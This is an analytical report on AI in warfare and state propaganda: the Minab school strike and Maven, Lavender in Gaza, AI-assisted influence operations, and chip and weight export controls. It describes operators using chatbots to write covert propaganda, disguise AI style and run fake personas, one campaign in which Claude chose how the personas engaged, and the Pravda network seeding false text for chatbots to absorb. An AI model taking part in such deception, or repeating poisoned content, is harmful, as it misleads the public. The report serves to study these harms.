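EconoTimes reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure as 156, including 26 teachers and seven parents. Iranian state media gave 168. Amnesty International could not corroborate a figure because it had no access to the site.

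Neither the US nor Israel claimed responsibility for the strike at first. The Israeli military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". ProPublica reported that a day later Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The US is the only country firing Tomahawks in this war.

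A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But it was May before Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June, Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

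### How the school became a target

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended attacking it on the first day. The sources said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

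The Decoder reports that the military missed an analyst's note saying the site was a school. If so, the government had the right information, but it never reached the people choosing targets. A language model could plausibly help with this, since such models search old notes well, but only if someone gives it access to the notes.

The UN mission says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). If planners were targeting him, Maven's list of facilities may have mattered less than Bloomberg's account suggests. But both accounts could be true, because an officer would more readily believe that a commander was in the building if the database listed it as an IRGC facility.

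Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people rather than software for the deadly strike on a school in Iran, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". But Klare reports that, according to Central Command's own preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

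David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. This was his own opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, and Bloomberg didn't report otherwise. But the software could still be partly at fault, because an officer who approves a bad recommendation without checking it makes a human error that the software helped cause.

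It is harder to say whether the US would have hit the school without Maven. A planner working by hand would have found the same wrong entry in the same records. In 1999, before Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. But a planner who spends hours on a target list has more chances to look at a recent photograph, and the UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable".

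None of these accounts identifies which part of Maven recommended the site. It could have been an algorithm that ranked database entries without using Claude. The strike is therefore fairly good evidence that fast targeting with old data is dangerous, but weak evidence about language models.

### The UN finding and the Pentagon's inquiry

The fact-finding mission on Iran, which the UN's Human Rights Council created in 2022, is made up of independent experts, not UN staff. In September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on 28 February. The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 civilians. Central Command denies carrying out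 the Lamerd strike.

According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission ruled out that missiles meant for the compound had hit the school by accident. It found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes, and concluded that the US had aimed at the building without properly checking what it was. The mission called this "beyond mere negligence" because American forces had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had attacked anyway.

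The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Its conclusion about who fired the missiles is well supported, since Cooper had more or less conceded it, but its conclusion about recklessness is less certain because the mission had to infer what American officers knew without their records or testimony. Neither conclusion depends on AI, since officers would have had to verify the target however they had found it.

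The Pentagon has much of the missing evidence. According to Egypt Independent, it gave its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April that Central Command has held ever since. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review was also late.

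In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow asked again on 13 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release them. Timing the release around an election would be suspicious, even though a long inquiry into a strike like this isn't suspicious in itself.

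### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts now get more information from public sources, and Central Command has tightened the rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

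These changes suggest that Central Command considers stale data a large part of the problem. They are sensible, and some are simple. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check needs no advanced AI, and it might well have saved the school if the public map was right.

But Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. Until an analyst fixes a wrong entry, other systems may go on using it. Flags also take time to resolve. If Maven raises 200 in a day and most are false alarms, officers may start dismissing them. No one outside the military knows how many flags it raises.

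### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to prevent civilian casualties, from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had decided to scrap a database of civilian-harm records and its work on an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Politico reported cuts of up to 90 percent in the Pentagon's oversight offices, according to the Daily Beast.

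The Pentagon's watchdog found that the department had not fully carried out any of the measures it was required to take against civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

Even the full staff of 40 could not have examined every target on the first day in Iran, but they could have concentrated on the riskiest ones, such as buildings in towns whose records nobody had updated for years. The school would have been an obvious one to check.

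The cuts also make it much harder to judge the effect of AI. The US went into the Iran war with more AI and fewer specialists than it had two years earlier, so a rise in civilian deaths could be due to either. Scrapping the database has removed some of the records needed for a comparison with earlier wars.

### Somalia and Syria before language models

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars, is the only public study that tries to compare civilian harm before and after the US adopted AI targeting. It covers Somalia and dates that adoption from the arrival of Project Maven's software at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after that date, and the study finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

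This software performed image recognition and was trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. It came into use almost five years before ChatGPT, so the study provides no direct evidence about general-purpose models.

The study is also weak evidence that the software caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so Shabibi can't compare them with strikes that didn't. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia at about the same time, in March 2017, and American forces then struck much more often. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians with or without AI. The study is better evidence against the supporters' claim, since any gain in accuracy was evidently too small to offset these changes.

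Shabibi also describes a strike in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said the people inside were farm workers driving home. Two of them died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

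If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people in it were a threat. Better image recognition would have found the vehicle sooner, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether those people were a threat.

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven's image recognition correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Such a program can still be useful if analysts use it only to decide where to look, but it is a poor substitute for an analyst. These figures are at least two years old, and the software has probably improved.

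### Lavender

The most specific claims about hurried review concern Lavender, Israel's system for scoring suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army let them treat its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

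According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The other 10 percent had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. At that error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list, although the rate may not hold outside the sample and Israel didn't attack everyone on the list.

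The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it meets the requirements of international law. In both accounts a person had to approve each target, but they differ on how thoroughly that person reviewed it. Six officers gave consistent accounts, which is fairly strong evidence that hurried approval happened but can't establish how common it was across the army.

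The army's rules on how many civilians a strike could kill may have endangered civilians more than Lavender's errors did. Some of the same officers said the army allowed strikes on a junior militant, often in his family home, that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Under that rule, thousands of civilians could have died even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

### How many minutes each target gets

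The following calculation illustrates why both sides care about speed. Its figure of 1,000 targets a day matches the first day in Iran, but the other numbers are invented.

Suppose each reviewer spends ten hours a day reviewing targets. The minutes available for each target are then the number of reviewers times 600, divided by the number of targets per day. Suppose also that 5 percent of the proposed targets, or 50 a day, are wrong, and that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time for each target.

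| Reviewers | Minutes per target | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong targets approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 30% | 35 |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| 100 | 60 | 90% | 5 |

At 20 seconds a target, a single officer could approve all 1,000 in less than six hours.

If a better model cuts the share of wrong targets from 5 percent to 1 percent and the 20 reviewers still catch 60 percent of errors, 4 wrong targets a day get through instead of 20. If the reviewers come to trust the model and catch only 20 percent, as laboratory work on automation bias suggests could happen, 8 get through, which is still far fewer than the original 20.

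Without the better model, the same 20 people review 100 targets a day and have two hours for each one. If 5 are wrong and they catch 90 percent of those, they approve one wrong target every two days. The faster campaign makes about as many errors per strike but between 8 and 16 times as many per day, so comparing only errors per strike would miss what are probably many more deaths.

The table simplifies real review, since planners can prepare targets before a war starts and commanders can give a bridge in the desert less time than a building in a city. It also assumes that reviewers have independent information to check each target against. If all 100 reviewers had looked up the Minab school in the same outdated database, an hour each would not have helped.

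### Separating the software from everything around it

Commanders can use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". Other former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

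It is unclear what counts as an effect of AI. Software that compares more sources could easily make strikes safer if the pace, rules and staff stay the same. But if an army buys the software to strike faster, the extra strikes are partly an effect of the software too. A study should therefore report both harm per strike and total harm.

The effects of rules of engagement and staffing are easier, in principle, to separate from those of the software, because commanders set both independently of it. In Gaza the reported limits on civilian deaths could account for much of the harm, and in Somalia the looser rules came months before Maven. At Minab the staff cuts came first, and the wrong entry was probably older still. The public evidence doesn't show that AI has made individual strikes either safer or more dangerous. It does suggest that AI has made it easier to strike quickly with too little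 checking. This is the more worrying finding because armies are buying the software largely for its speed.

### The records that would settle it

The most useful comparison would be between similar targets in the same campaign. Investigators could take several thousand strikes on buildings in towns, all under the same rules of engagement, and divide them by whether software or an analyst first proposed the target. For each strike, they would need to know how long the review took, which sources the reviewer opened, how many civilian deaths the planners expected and how many there were.

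Records used to judge AI-assisted targeting would have to include rejected targets too. Otherwise, a system that proposed many schools, all of which officers rejected, would look as good as one that proposed none. The records would also have to show whether a language model took part.

A campaign the size of the one in Iran would provide enough cases to compare error rates. If 1 percent of analysts' targets and 2 percent of the software's were wrong, 6,500 strikes of each kind would include about 65 and 130 errors, respectively, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

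Researchers could also compare headquarters that adopted Maven at different times. If civilian harm per strike changed at headquarters that had just adopted it, but not at those that didn't have it yet, the software would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to exclude headquarters where the rules or staffing changed in the same months.

Outside groups such as Airwars collect much of the information about who died from local reports, photographs and interviews, but only the military knows which strikes began with a software recommendation. If the Pentagon released the dates and locations of those past strikes, researchers could begin comparing civilian deaths in them with deaths in other strikes, without seeing the intelligence behind the targets.

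## What is publicly known about AI in state information operations

An information operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to influence what a population believes, often by hiding who is speaking. AI companies hold much of the evidence about these operations because they can often read what the operators type, whereas the armed forces hold most of the evidence about airstrikes. Soldiers run some information operations, but in the published cases the operators are often police, intelligence officers or hired contractors.

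OpenAI publishes the most detailed reports. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers and fraudsters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a year later OpenAI's count of covert influence operations alone had reached 30. Most of these operations used models for routine writing and paperwork, and few of their posts reached many people.

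### What operators use the models for

Most requests to AI models in these operations are for text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user gave instructions in Russian and received batches of comments in English. Accounts with no declared link to Rybar then posted the comments on X and Telegram.

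Operators also ask models to hide signs that AI wrote the text. A Russian user who wrote articles about African politics asked for a human journalist's style and no em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A news site in Ghana published one of the articles with the dashes deleted, which left a garbled sentence.

Many of these articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he exists. Chinese operators invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who supported an influencer critical of the US, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins to several platforms.

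In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence campaigns had used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on social media. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the persona's politics. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but Anthropic found no post that went viral.

State information operations also use AI for office work. Bot Mutiny reports that Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and that some of those reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with. This exaggeration is a problem for investigators because an operator's own report is often the only evidence of what an operation achieved.

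### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an expert on influence operations who later joined OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far a message travels from the accounts that started it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers the Iranian example in the table.

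| Category | How far the message spreads | Example | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Chinese posts about technology and US tariffs | Little or no engagement, according to OpenAI |
| 2 | Several platforms, no breakout | Chinese comments in an operation called "Nine-emdash Line" | Often no replies except from the operation's own accounts, according to OpenAI |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar's Russian network | Between 57 and 150,000 views for tweets from one batch, according to OpenAI |
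| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles by seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk |
| 5 | Prominent people respond or pass it on | Russian operation "Dark Clark" in Latin America | Press stories in Peru and Poland, and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny |
| 6 | A change of policy, or violence | None known | |

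The scale is useful because outsiders can apply it without knowing what people believed before or after seeing a post, but this also means it can't measure persuasion. It can also rank a smaller audience above a larger one. A Russian operation called "Stop News" drew about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI (2025) found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them. An article on a little-read regional news site can reach Category 4 with a fraction of that audience.

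The rating also covers the whole operation, including the parts that didn't involve AI. This matters for Dark Clark, the only Category 5 operation that OpenAI has reported disrupting. Its operators said that in May 2026 they sent Peruvian schools an email that appeared to come from Lima's education authority. The email told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles hate. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

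The same operators ran the Social Research Center, whose Latin American employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Much of what it published was the employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to help produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to prompt official denials. But a forged letter and a front organisation could have achieved much the same in 1985, and OpenAI, which reported on the case in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), itself compared the operation to those of "the pre-AI age".

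### Why most posts go nowhere

A single prompt produced seven of Rybar's tweets, six of which appeared on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both, so the number of followers probably affected views much more than the writing did.

Chinese operators have had the same difficulty attracting an audience, on a larger scale. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)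 also reported. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. None of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views.

However, view counts are the wrong measure for some of this unit's work. It also harassed Chinese dissidents abroad, for example by spreading a fake obituary of one of them. A threat may be aimed at only one person. According to the user's reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm those effects, but the Breakout Scale would not capture them even if they were real.

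OpenAI found across its 30 cases that operations tend to reach more people when real news outlets publish their material. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles on the conflict with the US and to write pitches to editors. One outlet that published the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, while the operators' social media comments got almost no response. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Fluent English may therefore help operators more when they pitch to editors than when they post on social media.

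Other companies' reports are less informative about reach. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of influence operations' use of Gemini. In July 2025, Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, over twice as many as a year earlier. That increase may reflect more fake content or better detection by Microsoft, but it doesn't show that more people are seeing the content.

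### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by a state research institute in 2010, describe a far more ambitious use of AI. Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the 399 pages in April 2025 and studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Mandarin. They have made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

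GoLaxy's main product is the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises how it works, from an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group:

1. The system collects each day's political news and posts, and tracks which arguments are spreading.
2. It picks out people worth influencing. GoLaxy claims to have narrowed 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong down to about 3,000 key people and 100 opinion leaders.
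3. AI tools write text in different styles for different audiences.
4. Hundreds of fake accounts post, comment and share, all controlled from one dashboard.

For Taiwan, GoLaxy had profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household records, roughly one for every inhabitant. It planned to sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, and to build at least 100 personas that could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English. It listed as a client the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan.

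The papers are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but much weaker evidence of what it has done, since some of them are sales pitches. The company publicly says it analyses public opinion and claimed only in private that it could reshape that opinion, according to the New York Times report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company. GoLaxy itself called creating convincing accounts a bottleneck, because platforms keep detecting them. Defense One (2025) noted that direct government control of the company has not been publicly confirmed.

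Press accounts of the leak sometimes go further than the papers do. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* calls the personas "already operational" and reports files on at least 117 Republican members of Congress. The Online Citizen instead describes a database of everyone in the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. One outlet may have misread the number 117. GoLaxy denied the Times's account, but Goldstein saw pages about its government ties disappear from its website after the newspaper asked for comment.

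GoLaxy is one of several companies doing this work. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) finds that for-profit firms help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. Such firms leave behind contracts and sales material, which makes them easier to investigate than an intelligence service. Governments can also impose sanctions on them.

### Text written for chatbots

Operations that lack followers can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already use. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people visit the sites. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were aimed at AI models and called the method "LLM grooming".

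A chatbot can pick up such text during training or when it searches the web for an answer. The risk is greatest when someone asks about an obscure false claim that no reliable outlet has debunked, because the network's pages may then make up most of the search results.

Two tests from 2025 gave very different estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's false stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 of these stories, and they repeated the falsehoods 33 percent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5 percent of answers. Eight percent of answers cited the network's sites, mostly on subjects that better sources had barely covered. The wording and choice of questions probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Both tests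 are now old, and neither measured how often real users ask such questions, so it isn't clear how many people the network has misled.

### American and allied operations

The US armed forces also want AI for influence work. In August 2025 The Intercept published a procurement document in which US Special Operations Command sought systems of cooperating AI agents to increase the scale of its influence operations abroad. An earlier document, from 2024, included a request for the means to create convincing fake internet users. OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian users for doing this. A spokesperson for the command said its operations follow US law and do not target the American public.

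These documents show only what the command wanted, as with the Chinese army's tenders for DeepSeek. No public evidence shows that the command has run a campaign with a general-purpose model.

In 2022, Stanford researchers and the analysis firm Graphika studied covert pro-American accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Meta later linked some of the accounts to people associated with the US military. Most posts got a handful of likes, and only 19 percent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. American operators apparently had as much trouble finding an audience as Chinese operators did.

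A campaign linked to Israel, a US ally, used ChatGPT. In May 2024 OpenAI banned accounts run by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, which had used them to write comments about the Gaza war. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which was aimed partly at US lawmakers. The ministry denied involvement. Like most of the other campaigns, it attracted little genuine engagement.

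### What persuasion experiments found

The low reach of these operations seems to conflict with experiments in which models change people's minds fairly easily. In the largest experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved average agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short message by the same model, and over a third of their effect remained a month later.

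The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and figures, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is a reason to doubt that GoLaxy's psychological profiles help much in writing messages. They could still help it choose whom to contact.

Written propaganda also persuaded people in an experiment with 8,221 Americans, which Josh Goldstein and colleagues reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). The articles were based on real foreign propaganda. About 24 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. A newer model would presumably write at least as well, but the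 original articles already persuaded many of the people who read them.

The experiments guaranteed attention, which operators lack. Researchers paid the participants, who in the British study talked with the model for about nine minutes on average. Nobody had to find the participants or avoid having an account removed before talking to them. By contrast, the Chinese user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days.

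Suppose operators post 1,000 comments, 50 people see each one, and one in a hundred of those people has a long conversation with the model. Even if the model shifts the views of those 500 people by ten points each, no national poll will detect it. But the shift could matter if all 500 were legislators, or voters in a very close local race.

This could change if fake accounts get better at holding conversations. The promoters of a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, already used ChatGPT to answer real people on Substack, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Their replies mostly asked people to follow the institute, which makes little use of the model's ability to persuade. A persona that argued patiently in private messages would be much closer to the British experiment. It would also leave few public traces, so an effective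 operation could still get a low rating on the Breakout Scale.

### What company reports leave out

The evidence that these operations reach few people comes mainly from companies investigating their own users. These companies have some interest both in appearing vigilant and in making the harm look small. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a Category 5 rating, which suggests that it doesn't always play down the harm. A bigger problem is that clumsy operators are easier to catch, so the published cases may understate, by an unknown amount, what skilled operators achieve.

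Much of the work also looks innocent. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (July 2026) revealed invoices for ordinary subscriptions, at a little over €20 a month, that led to a coordinator of Russian influence work in the Central African Republic. His network, Politology, now answers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. OpenAI traced the subscriptions to a group of accounts used mainly for translating and summarising press coverage, and suspended the accounts. No filter could reasonably block requests to summarise the news, so OpenAI needed outsiders to identify who was making them.

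Leaks can also reveal activities that don't involve a chatbot. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* draws on 76 internal documents from the same Russian network, including accounting records, and reports that 7.3 million euros was set aside for disinformation. An AI company could not have learned the budget from the translation requests alone.

Company reports cover almost no use of open-weight models, because developers don't receive the prompts when people run these models on their own machines. OpenAI learned that Chinese police units had tried DeepSeek and Qwen this way only because one user carelessly asked ChatGPT to polish reports about the trials. Other units may not reveal their use like this.

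The reports also contain little about the companies' own governments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the company's task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". STOIC is an exception, but it was a private firm using ordinary accounts. If Special Operations Command used a model on a classified network to run personas, the developer might be unable to see the prompts, as in Anthropic's case, or might see them only through security-cleared staff who couldn't publish what they saw.

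Independent researchers could correct some of this if AI companies gave them access to a random sample of suspicious accounts from every country, including accounts the companies had decided not to ban. They could then estimate how many operations the published reports omit and check whether investigators are more lenient toward friendly governments. Strict privacy rules would be essential, since the sample would include the chats of ordinary campaigners and journalists.

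They would also need data from social media platforms on how many real people saw each post. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request such data from the largest platforms. But the platforms have cut back the teams that look for fake accounts, which makes detection harder, according to a discussion with Goldstein and Benson on Lawfare. With both sets of records, researchers could match a model's text to the posts that used it and survey people who had seen them. To study American operations on classified networks, they would also need the Pentagon's records, which only cleared officials and congressional overseers might be able to see at present.

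## Export controls on chips, models and open weights

An AI company can cut off a foreign operator by closing its account, but it can't do this to a foreign army that runs a model on its own machines. Governments have an older way to keep technology from foreign armies: requiring a licence to export it. In the US, a civilian agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the department used these powers against two general-purpose models that Anthropic had just released.

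### How the controls work

The bureau's main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, such as lasers, machine tools and fast chips, and gives each a classification number. The number and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. The bureau can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as barring the buyer from reselling the goods.

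Other rules depend on the customer. The bureau publishes lists of foreign companies and institutes that nobody may supply without a licence. It has separate rules for military and military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which can cover goods that aren't on the list of controlled items. It can also privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence.

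A listed company can try to avoid these rules by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but it suspended that change in November. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

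A licensing officer can often guess what a product is for. A missile guidance unit, for example, has few civilian uses. With a general-purpose model, the officer has to rely on what is known about the customer, because a hospital summarising patient notes and an army summarising intercepted calls can use exactly the same file.

A model file is also easy to move. A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 26 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Copying the file leaves the original with the seller, so checking the seller's stock won't reveal a diverted copy.

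Most users never receive a model's weights, only its answers. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), a government-relations strategist points out that lawmakers designed export controls for separate transfers of an identifiable item. It is hard to identify the item when a user in Toronto asks a model in Virginia to fix some code.

Chips are much easier to control than model weights. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and an army that wants to train a large model needs thousands of them.

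### From October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT appeared, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that the move got little press coverage at the time. The rules limited a chip's computing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the limits, which the bureau tightened a year later.

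In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three groups for chip exports and, for the first time, controlled model weights. A new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for excluding any model whose weights the developer had published. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing the weights, which would also make them available to the armies the rule was meant to keep them from.

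Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the formal repeal came only in late 2026. Until then, the rule on weights apparently remained in the regulations, but nobody enforced it.

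Policy on selling chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, a chip designed to meet the earlier limits. In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. The bureau began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026, on condition that buyers did not use the chips for military purposes. American officials can't easily check that condition once the chips are in a Chinese data centre.

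The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could largely avoid the controls by renting time on American chips in a third country, such as Malaysia, because the chips never entered China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is an American company or its subsidiary. The bureau chose those five countries because of the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

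EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records of an investigation into chip diversion involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

### Llama and DeepSeek

The best-documented case of a foreign military adapting an American model involves Meta's Llama. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool they had made by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research body. The researchers hoped the tool would help with intelligence analysis and operational decisions. Reuters reported on the paper that November, and on another in which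 researchers at a state aircraft company used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

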